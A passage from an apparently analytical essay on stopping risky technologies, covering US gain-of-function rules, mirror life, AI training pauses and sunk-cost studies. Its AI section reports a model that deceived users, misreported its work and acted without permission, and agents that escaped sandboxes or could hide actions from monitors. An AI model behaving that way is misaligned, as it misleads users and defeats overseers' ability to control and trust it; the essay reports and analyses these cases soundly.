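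Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review by a health department panel. The panel had to consider the risks before an agency could fund work "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects reached it. Funding officials decided which projects to refer, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2023 that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, which allowed work to go ahead without review.

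A policy of May 2024 would have made universities screen a wider range of research themselves and refer the riskiest proposals for further review. It was to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump scrapped it by executive order the day before. NIH's *Implementation Update* said that a replacement would follow within 120 days and that dangerous gain-of-function research should stop until then. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

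| Year | American measure | Point at which somebody could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | Before the experiment, mainly on containment |
| 2011–12 | NSABB review of the H5N1 papers | After the experiment, before publication |
| 2013 | Framework for H5N1 proposals | Before funding, for one virus and later two |
| 2014 | Pause on influenza, SARS and MERS | Before new funding, with a request to stop current work |
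| 2017 | Review of potential pandemic pathogens | Before funding, if officials referred the project |
| 2024 | Wider screening by universities | Before funding, but it never took effect |
| 2026 | Funding ban | Before a scientist applies, and again if results change |

### The ban of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes and that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful, helping it spread, helping it resist treatment or evade detection, changing which hosts it can infect and reviving an extinct microbe. In NIH's announcement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya,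 called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

A second category covers work that might lead to one of the seven outcomes without aiming at it. Before applying for funding, a scientist must state in writing whether a project falls into either category. If it may, the scientist and a university committee weigh its risks and benefits. If the agency wants to fund the project, a single independent board for the whole government reviews the full assessment and a plan for preventing the forbidden outcome, normally within 90 days. The board can also check up to a quarter of the projects scientists have declared harmless.

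The rules also cover unexpected results, which no review of a proposal can catch. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a mouse virus they had altered to try to control pests had unexpectedly become lethal, even to many vaccinated mice. Under the 2026 policy, a scientist who gets a result like that must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise or report such a result can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The penalty may encourage scientists to look carefully, but it also gives someone who has missed a danger a strong reason to keep quiet.

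The ban applies only to federal money, so Congress would have to pass a law to stop privately funded work. Institutions that take federal money must report such work each year, but those that take none are only urged to follow similar rules. Purely computational research also remains legal, even when scientists use it to design new microbes, unless it involves a country or institution on a restricted list.

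### What virologists object to

Scientists who disagree about how risky the research is agree that the rules are hard to interpret. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control, is one of them. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), he thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, says the policy will discourage all research on infectious disease.

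The wording leaves a lot to judgement. For instance, the list includes changing which animals a microbe can infect, but researchers may need to do that to have an animal in which to test a treatment. The ban then applies only if the work "could" do serious harm to society. Officials define such harm with examples as different as a surge in hospital admissions, a loss of farm trade and the release of dangerous information. They ask reviewers to consider outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood" but don't give a number.

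When officials apply a broad definition cautiously, the people who know the projects best may have no authority to clear them, as happened in the pause that began in 2025. That June, NIH ordered staff to end projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest, and said it would accept no requests for exceptions. The agency's infectious disease institute listed projects that might fall under the order, then removed those its staff judged harmless. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told them to submit the full list, and the agency defended this in a statement that OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reposted. A final decision on the projects had to wait for the new policy.

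The government paused 40 projects in all, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic. Some of the other paused work was on antibodies and had no direct link to a pathogen. Tuberculosis also kills more than a million people a year, so delaying research on it does serious harm if that research would have produced something useful. Drug-resistant strains are dangerous, and a few of the projects may have deserved a closer look, but it is hard to believe that all of them needed to stop for more than a year while officials wrote the rules.

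The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the policy will weaken the country's defences. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that might help to detect or treat disease. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar worries among specialists in infectious disease and laboratory safety.

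Better facilities would reduce the chance of an accident, but they would not remove the objection to publishing instructions for a dangerous virus. The policy does not ban work on vaccines and other treatments. Under it, reviewers are to weigh an experiment's possible medical benefits against its possible harm. How well this protects useful projects will depend on the board, which had not yet been set up when the critics spoke.

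In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against gain-of-function research, defends the broad wording. He argues that no list can cover every possibility, so uncertain cases need individual review. He has a point, because people working from a list of microbes tend to overlook anything not on it, and the 2013 framework covered a single virus. He also notes that most of the seven outcomes come from the Fink committee's 2004 list, and that the ban would cover the H5N1 experiments.

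Those experiments are the easiest case for the new policy, since the scientists intended the outcome that worried people. The tuberculosis projects are much harder. An official reading a proposal knows less than one reading a finished paper, and can make up for that only by stopping some work that would have been harmless. A fast and competent board would stop fewer harmless projects, and for less time, and publishing its reasons would help scientists predict its decisions, whereas an open-ended pause has neither advantage.

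The agencies have been slow to issue the guidance that would settle these questions. The policy gives them 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November 2026, and says the flagged projects will stay paused until the agency has its own rules. In late November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still told them to watch for the guidance and described the projects as paused. If the list was up to date, scientists had by then waited about seventeen months without a decision.

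### Mirror life

Biologists have begun to discuss refusing *mirror life* before anyone can make it. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms, with a 299-page technical report to support them. They were mostly worried about bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect mirror bacteria, which could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able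 to attack them either.

The authors thought such a bacterium was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, gives a range of ten to thirty years. Several of the authors had once had the long-term goal of making a mirror organism themselves, but gave it up after studying the risks. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. She had less to lose than Rotblat when he left Los Alamos, because her field had no deadline, no factory and no military sponsor.

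Refusing to make mirror bacteria now gives up rather little. Mirror-image molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make many of them without a living cell. A mirror bacterium might eventually produce them more cheaply. Those who want a ban generally propose to forbid only the organism and still allow the molecules.

It is harder to say where research towards a mirror organism should stop. A mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins, for instance, would help drug makers but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Laboratories have already made some mirror-image components, and a few have said they want to build a living cell. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that almost everyone agrees nobody should create mirror life,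 yet preventing it is proving harder than one might expect.

A RAND strategy, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that governments have to act before the first mirror organism exists, because that organism might already be impossible to contain. A hydrogen bomb, by contrast, could be tested once without destroying the world, which is why Bush could propose the first test as a place to stop. RAND's researchers also see few reliable warning signs along the way, so they doubt that governments could wait and adjust. They want the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, above all China, because a secret or allies-only effort could set off the competition it was meant to prevent.

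This argument is strong if the first mirror cell is hardy. But a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, and the first one might be too feeble to live outside a dish. Scientists would then still have time to stop. Relying on that time would be a gamble, because even a feeble cell would show that mirror bacteria are possible, and others could learn from it how to make a tougher one.

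Critics of the warning also point out that nobody has ever observed a mirror organism. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, on the news site kz24.news, British government science advisers noted that a mirror-image structure might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells. 虎嗅网 reports that scientists are divided over whether to impose a ban at this stage. Cara (2026) says in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some researchers who expect mirror organisms to become possible have been pushing to ban or heavily restrict the work.

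So far, institutions have mostly issued recommendations on mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee called in 2025 for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and researchers met to discuss the problem in Paris and Manchester that year. kz24.news reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of possibly catastrophic consequences, and that another conference took place in Singapore on 28 September. No government is known to have outlawed mirror life.

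The July 2026 US policy bans federal funding for making a microbe more harmful, and a footnote adds that this "includes creation of mirror organisms". Few people seem to have noticed at first. Three days after the policy came out, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out any response. The footnote does not mention components, so a scientist building part of a mirror cell would have to work out whether the project had a realistic chance of leading to a whole one.

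A ban on mirror life would be harder to revise than the rules that followed Asilomar. The NIH could relax those rules because scientists kept working with weakened bacteria and found them safe. Researchers can test how mirror-image molecules interact with an immune system, and may learn that the danger is smaller or larger than they feared. But they could not observe how a mirror bacterium behaves without making one, which the ban would forbid.

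## AI models: cancelled releases, paused training and proposals for earlier gates

AI developers have begun to review safety earlier, as the American government did with pathogen research. They used to concentrate on whether a finished model was safe to release. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, each halted some training because of what their models had done before release. OpenAI also began to require a written safety argument before major training runs.

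### Where a developer can stop

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, which the developer adjusts during training. The developer can stop at six points between ordering the chips and giving the model away.

| Step | What happens | What nobody can undo afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying compute | The developer buys or rents thousands of specialised chips | Little, while the chips stay in large data centres; if they scatter among many owners, governments may never find them all |
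| Initial training | The developer trains the model to predict text, which produces a *base model* | The weights exist, and anyone who obtains them can copy them |
| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, and software rewards the successful attempts | Anything the model does to outside computers if it gets out of its test environment |
| Use inside the company | Staff use the model to write code and do research | Discoveries made with its help, including ways to build stronger models |
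| Public release | Customers use the model on the company's computers | What customers have already done with it, though the company can still switch it off |
| Publication of weights | Anyone can download the model and run it | Public access, because nobody can recall the copies |

Stopping an AI model becomes much harder once its weights exist, and harder still once they leave the company. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window*, but a few chips are enough to run it. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

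The money at stake doesn't rise in the same way, because a developer that drops one model can use the same chips for the next. Abandoning a single model can therefore be cheap, but halting progress would leave investors with data centres built for more powerful models. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion.

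### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and Codex, its tool for programmers, in October. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had come out less than a month earlier.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the interview at length.

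Jain told the Associated Press (2026) that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against unauthorised behaviour. The two may be connected, since training that rewards a model for finishing a task can also reward it for ignoring obstacles it should respect, such as the need for permission. OpenAI said it would look for the root cause.

OpenAI kept the base model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company plans to train the model further with reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, and to build later versions of GPT-6 from it. OpenAI therefore lost some training, some testing and whatever it would have earned from an October launch. Zwentendorf's owners had no comparable way to make their reactor acceptable to voters.

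Testing a finished model gave OpenAI good evidence, because its staff could observe what the model did instead of guessing. But cancelling the release protected only customers and the people their use of the model might have affected. The model could already have done harm outside the company during reinforcement learning.

The model was also fairly easy to refuse, because an assistant that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product. Zvi notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on television that the decision was part of the normal course of business. The case is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do with a model that pleased its customers but endangered other people.

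### Training pauses in August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after their *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, reached outside computer systems without permission.

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI later said it had started that run on 28 August.

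The company's second reason to slow down was preliminary evidence that Astra, which it had not yet released, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at a level that its own rules call Critical. Those rules, in the *Preparedness Framework v2* of April 2025, bar OpenAI from releasing a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with Critical capability must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group recommends what is needed, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

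The rule for development was older than the 2025 text. The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, allowed the company to develop a model further only if the remaining risk, after safeguards, was no worse than "high". Altman was right when he said in September that the industry's older frameworks had focused mainly on releasing finished models, but OpenAI had already committed on paper to an earlier gate. The rule delayed work on Astra but didn't end it, and OpenAI released Astra in September with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

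The new safeguards require computing power as well as time. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it runs and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. A pause causes a single delay, whereas monitoring uses computing power on every run. OpenAI estimates that it uses about a fifth as much as the activity it covers.

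The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. GPT-6.1 Astra was not among them, so the cancelled release and the pause were separate decisions, although they came eight days apart.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. Some of these let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what it found and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said it had found no route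 that agents could trivially use to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

The public learned the details on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause may well have made training safer, but OpenAI decided for itself when the defences were good enough, and outsiders could not object before training restarted.

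Anthropic's pause was narrower. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities. It said it had also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It set this gate in advance, before it had much revenue to lose. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

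Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. It had hoped its policy would encourage rivals and governments to adopt similar rules, but they had not gone far enough to make pausing alone worthwhile. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

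Critics thought the company had given up the promise just as it was starting to matter. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, but the company could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had strong competitors. Between 2023 and 2026 its models became more capable and its business grew much larger, so it had more to lose by keeping its promise. A company can rewrite its own rule when the rule starts to constrain it, and no outsider had the power to hold Anthropic to the original.

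Six months after withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway. Both companies seem to have responded more to incidents than to their advance promises, although OpenAI's rule for Critical models also contributed. A developer that waits for an incident can learn only from harm that has already begun, which is acceptable when the incident is small and somebody notices it.

### A safety case before reinforcement learning

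OpenAI proposed a more regular procedure on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would amount to a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI would apply the idea before deployment, while models are still being trained.

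*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the procedure would work. The training team writes the safety case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. Someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new problem later undermines the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every run that relied on it. Training also stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

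This is a full gate. Requiring dissent also gives objectors an official channel, which the scientists who opposed using the atomic bomb never had. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines would give auditors and the board's safety committee only access to the documents.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because models show new and complicated behaviour at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI set out safeguards for those later steps in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which calls for containing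 models during research, testing and closely monitoring them during internal use, and protecting against misuse after release.

### Limits tied to a measure of ability

On 30 November OpenAI went further and called for limits across the industry. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they can still monitor what their models do. The proposal builds on an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

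OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester takes a passage, divides it into n pieces and records the probability p that the model gave to each piece that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-four probability has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

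A gate could use perplexity, which takes little computing to measure. Developers can also forecast it fairly well from the amount of data and computing they plan to use, so they could apply a limit before initial training starts. Comparing models from different companies would be harder, because perplexity depends on the test passage and on how each model divides text into pieces, and the companies would have to agree on both.

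The larger difficulty is that a model can predict text well and still behave badly. OpenAI thinks it can make an acceptable model from the same base model that produced GPT-6.1 Astra. If so, nobody could have used the base model's perplexity to determine which version would deceive its users. OpenAI accepts that developers would also need other evaluations, and many of those require a trained model.

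### What the laws reach

Current laws mostly apply when a company offers a model to the public. The European Union's AI Act also applies during training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ computing operations, or after learning that it will, but does not need permission to continue. The Commission can restrict a model or order it off the market only after release.

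California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new model when they release it. They must also summarise for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Neither state requires developers to get a licence before training a model.

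OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its European and Californian duties, reflects this emphasis. It covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight. The Californian law's effect will depend on how the state implements it, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices to affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

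Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has tried to create a gate through the courts. He sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked for a temporary injunction. Engadget reports that he wanted to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight, whereas Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes the request as a ban on deploying them without outside checks. An order covering only deployment would not have applied to either of OpenAI's paused training programmes.

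### Stopping before the weights exist

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should be able to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. He would consider a review before reinforcement learning too late if the base model was already dangerous or easy to make dangerous.

He lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

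| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world or war between major powers |
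| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspection; weak enforcement |

Barnett considers it harder to undo a discovery than to reduce society's dependence on AI, whereas Collingridge thought the main obstacle to controlling a technology was everything people had built around it. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. Still, the reasoning behind the first row is strong, because governments can eventually replace a product that people rely on but cannot make the world's engineers forget a method.

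Barnett's clearest example is deletion, and he calls verifying it an unsolved problem. If a government decided that a new model was too dangerous to exist and the developer erased it, other states would still have no proof that every copy was gone. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves earlier versions. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded all of this, someone might have extracted the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer would be in the best position to do that.

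Better training methods are even harder to contain. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a dangerous model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 at the slower rate and about 28 at the faster one. Inspectors could hardly overlook a site with 11,000 chips. On these estimates, a limit on large training runs could work for years or fail almost at once.

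For now, Barnett recommends that governments prepare for a possible halt but not impose one. He says they should track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large data centres instead. They should also keep chip production concentrated in a few places, pay for research on monitoring, and require companies to report what their models can do. He thinks these measures would impose relatively small burdens today and let governments order a halt later if they wanted one. The measures would still burden chip buyers to some extent and intrude on companies' secrets, but much less than a ban would.

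Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model very broadly, including any model that could substantially help to build a directly harmful one and any that somebody could modify to do so. He says existing systems do not qualify. People impressed by AI's current contribution to AI research might disagree, and if they are right, part of the opportunity to refuse such models has already passed.

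### Objections to earlier gates

A reviewer who decides before a model exists cannot test it and has to rely on forecasts. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for releasing a series of gradually more powerful models and learning from each, partly because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra gives this argument some support, because OpenAI's staff found by testing the model that it behaved worse than its predecessor.

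Barnett agrees that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained. He adds that tests often miss important abilities and that there may be no clear sign before a point of no return. He concludes that governments should act early, while OpenAI concluded in 2023 that developers should learn by doing. They differ mainly over whether people could recover from the first serious mistake. Learning from experience works well when a model deceives a few testers, but it would fail if a model escaped control for good.

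OpenAI's position has since moved somewhat towards Barnett's. The company still wants to build more capable models, but it now asks for evidence of safety before some training because its models have caused problems during development. Reviewing a partly trained model is a compromise between the two approaches. Reviewers can test saved versions of the model as training proceeds, but its weights already exist by then.

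A developer that stops may fall behind. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Asianet Newsable. OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have argued for continued rapid development, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

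Rivalry has not prevented short pauses. OpenAI made two within three months and remained one of the leading developers. A year-long pause would be a much harder test. Longer restraint can be easier if it is conditional. Zvi suggested that Anthropic respond to the cancelled release by holding back its most powerful new models until the end of 2026, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. Each company could see what the other released, so they would need little trust in each other. But they could not see each other's training, where much of the danger now arises.

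Shared standards would be more effective if someone could check compliance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, according to the same post. Altman has said that companies can start this work without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law, but that they would need governments' help with international coordination. Barnett likewise thinks a lasting halt would need agreement between the United States and China, with inspections that neither would accept today. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

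Delay also means forgoing benefits. OpenAI credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattack. For example, while testing its defences during the September pause, the company found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web, and Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions. The same ability to find flaws makes such agents dangerous when they escape.

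The benefits lost to a gate depend on what it stops and for how long. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, so they would lose only the improvements that later ones would have brought. Altman accepts a slower pace as a worthwhile trade-off but rules out stopping, in remarks reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. An eleven-day pause delays a new medicine by eleven days at most. A halt lasting decades could lead to many deaths if AI would otherwise have produced important treatments, so its supporters would need strong evidence that the danger from AI was greater.

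## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists seventeen refusals, roughly in order of how far each technology had got. It leaves out the objections to using the atomic bomb and to building the hydrogen bomb, because no government acted on them. Exit costs exclude money already spent.

| Case | Stage at refusal | Exit cost | Harm done first | Who resisted | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
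| Secrecy about fission, 1939 | Idea | Credit for a discovery | None | Joliot's laboratory | No |
| Danish nuclear power, 1985 | Idea | Almost none | None | Electricity companies | So far, but under review |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | Idea | Little | None | A few laboratories | Too early to tell |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Funded research | Seven months' delay | None known | Hardly anyone | Scientists lifted it as planned |
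| H5N1 papers, 2011 | Working demonstration | Health researchers lose the details | None known | Flu researchers | No, advisers reversed it within months |
| Thalidomide, United States, 1960–61 | Working demonstration | Almost none | About 17 babies | Merrell | Yes, until new uses from 1998 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Working demonstration | Retraining and a missed launch | None known | Nobody in public | Too early to tell |
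| Zwentendorf, 1978 | End of build-out | 6 to 9 billion schillings | None | Government and owners | Yes |
| Shoreham, 1989 | End of build-out | $965 million | None | LILCO | Yes |
| South African atomic bombs, 1989 | Use, in the arsenal | Small | None known | Hardly anyone, since few knew | Yes |
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Use, in the arsenal | Small | None in war | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Yes, though the Soviet Union kept its own |
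| American chemical weapons, 1985–2023 | Use, in the arsenal | About $40 billion | Pollution from dumping | Neighbours, over the method | Yes |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Use | Some months' sales | At least 17 workers dead | Ethyl and its owners | No, sales resumed in 1926 |
| Thalidomide, West Germany, 1961 | Use | Little, apart from compensation | About 5,000 babies | Grünenthal | Yes |
| German reactors, 2011 | Use | €2.43 billion, plus replacement power | Little by comparison | Reactor owners | Yes |
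| American leaded petrol, 1973–96 | Dependence | $608 million in 1986 alone | A large share of 824 million lost IQ points | Ethyl | Yes, for cars |
| CFCs, 1987–2010 | Dependence | About $21 billion for the United States | Ozone loss lasting past 2060 | DuPont, until 1988 | Almost everywhere |

Exit costs do not rise steadily with the stages in the table. South Africa dismantled six finished atomic bombs for very little, whereas Long Island paid nearly a billion dollars to give up a power station that had never sold any electricity. Harm doesn't follow the stages closely either. Thalidomide injured thousands of babies within four years, while the Zwentendorf nuclear plant injured nobody.

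The later refusals have lasted better. Of the ten that came at or after the end of build-out, only the 1925 suspension of leaded petrol collapsed. Of the seven earlier ones, two failed within months, scientists deliberately lifted another, and Denmark is reconsidering a fourth. People who refuse late can often point to harm that has already happened, and they tend to destroy the plant or the weapons. After an early refusal the technology remains untried, so its supporters can always argue that the danger was imaginary.

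### Reluctance to write off a project

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one has already committed to it. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested it on 240 business students playing a company executive. Half chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, and the rest read that somebody else had chosen. Some then learned that the chosen division had done well over the next five years, and others that it had done badly. All the students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

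Students who had picked the failing division themselves gave it about 65 per cent of the new money, while those who had inherited the same choice gave it less than half. Both groups saw the same accounts, so the difference seemed to come from having made the decision.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers, half as many again as in the original. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. However, Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, and the Polish team left this out. Ministers and chief executives have to defend their choices in public, so the missing step may be the one that matters outside a laboratory. *A Replication and Extension of Three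 Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a study with methods fixed in advance, found partial support for Staw. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists the Polish failure and one mixed result. Personal responsibility probably makes people persist in some settings, but the evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested how money already spent affects decisions to spend more. They asked students to imagine running a company that had nearly finished developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last tenth of the research budget on finishing it. In another version, the company had spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee proposed using the last $1 million of its research funds to develop one. Only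 10 of 60 students agreed.

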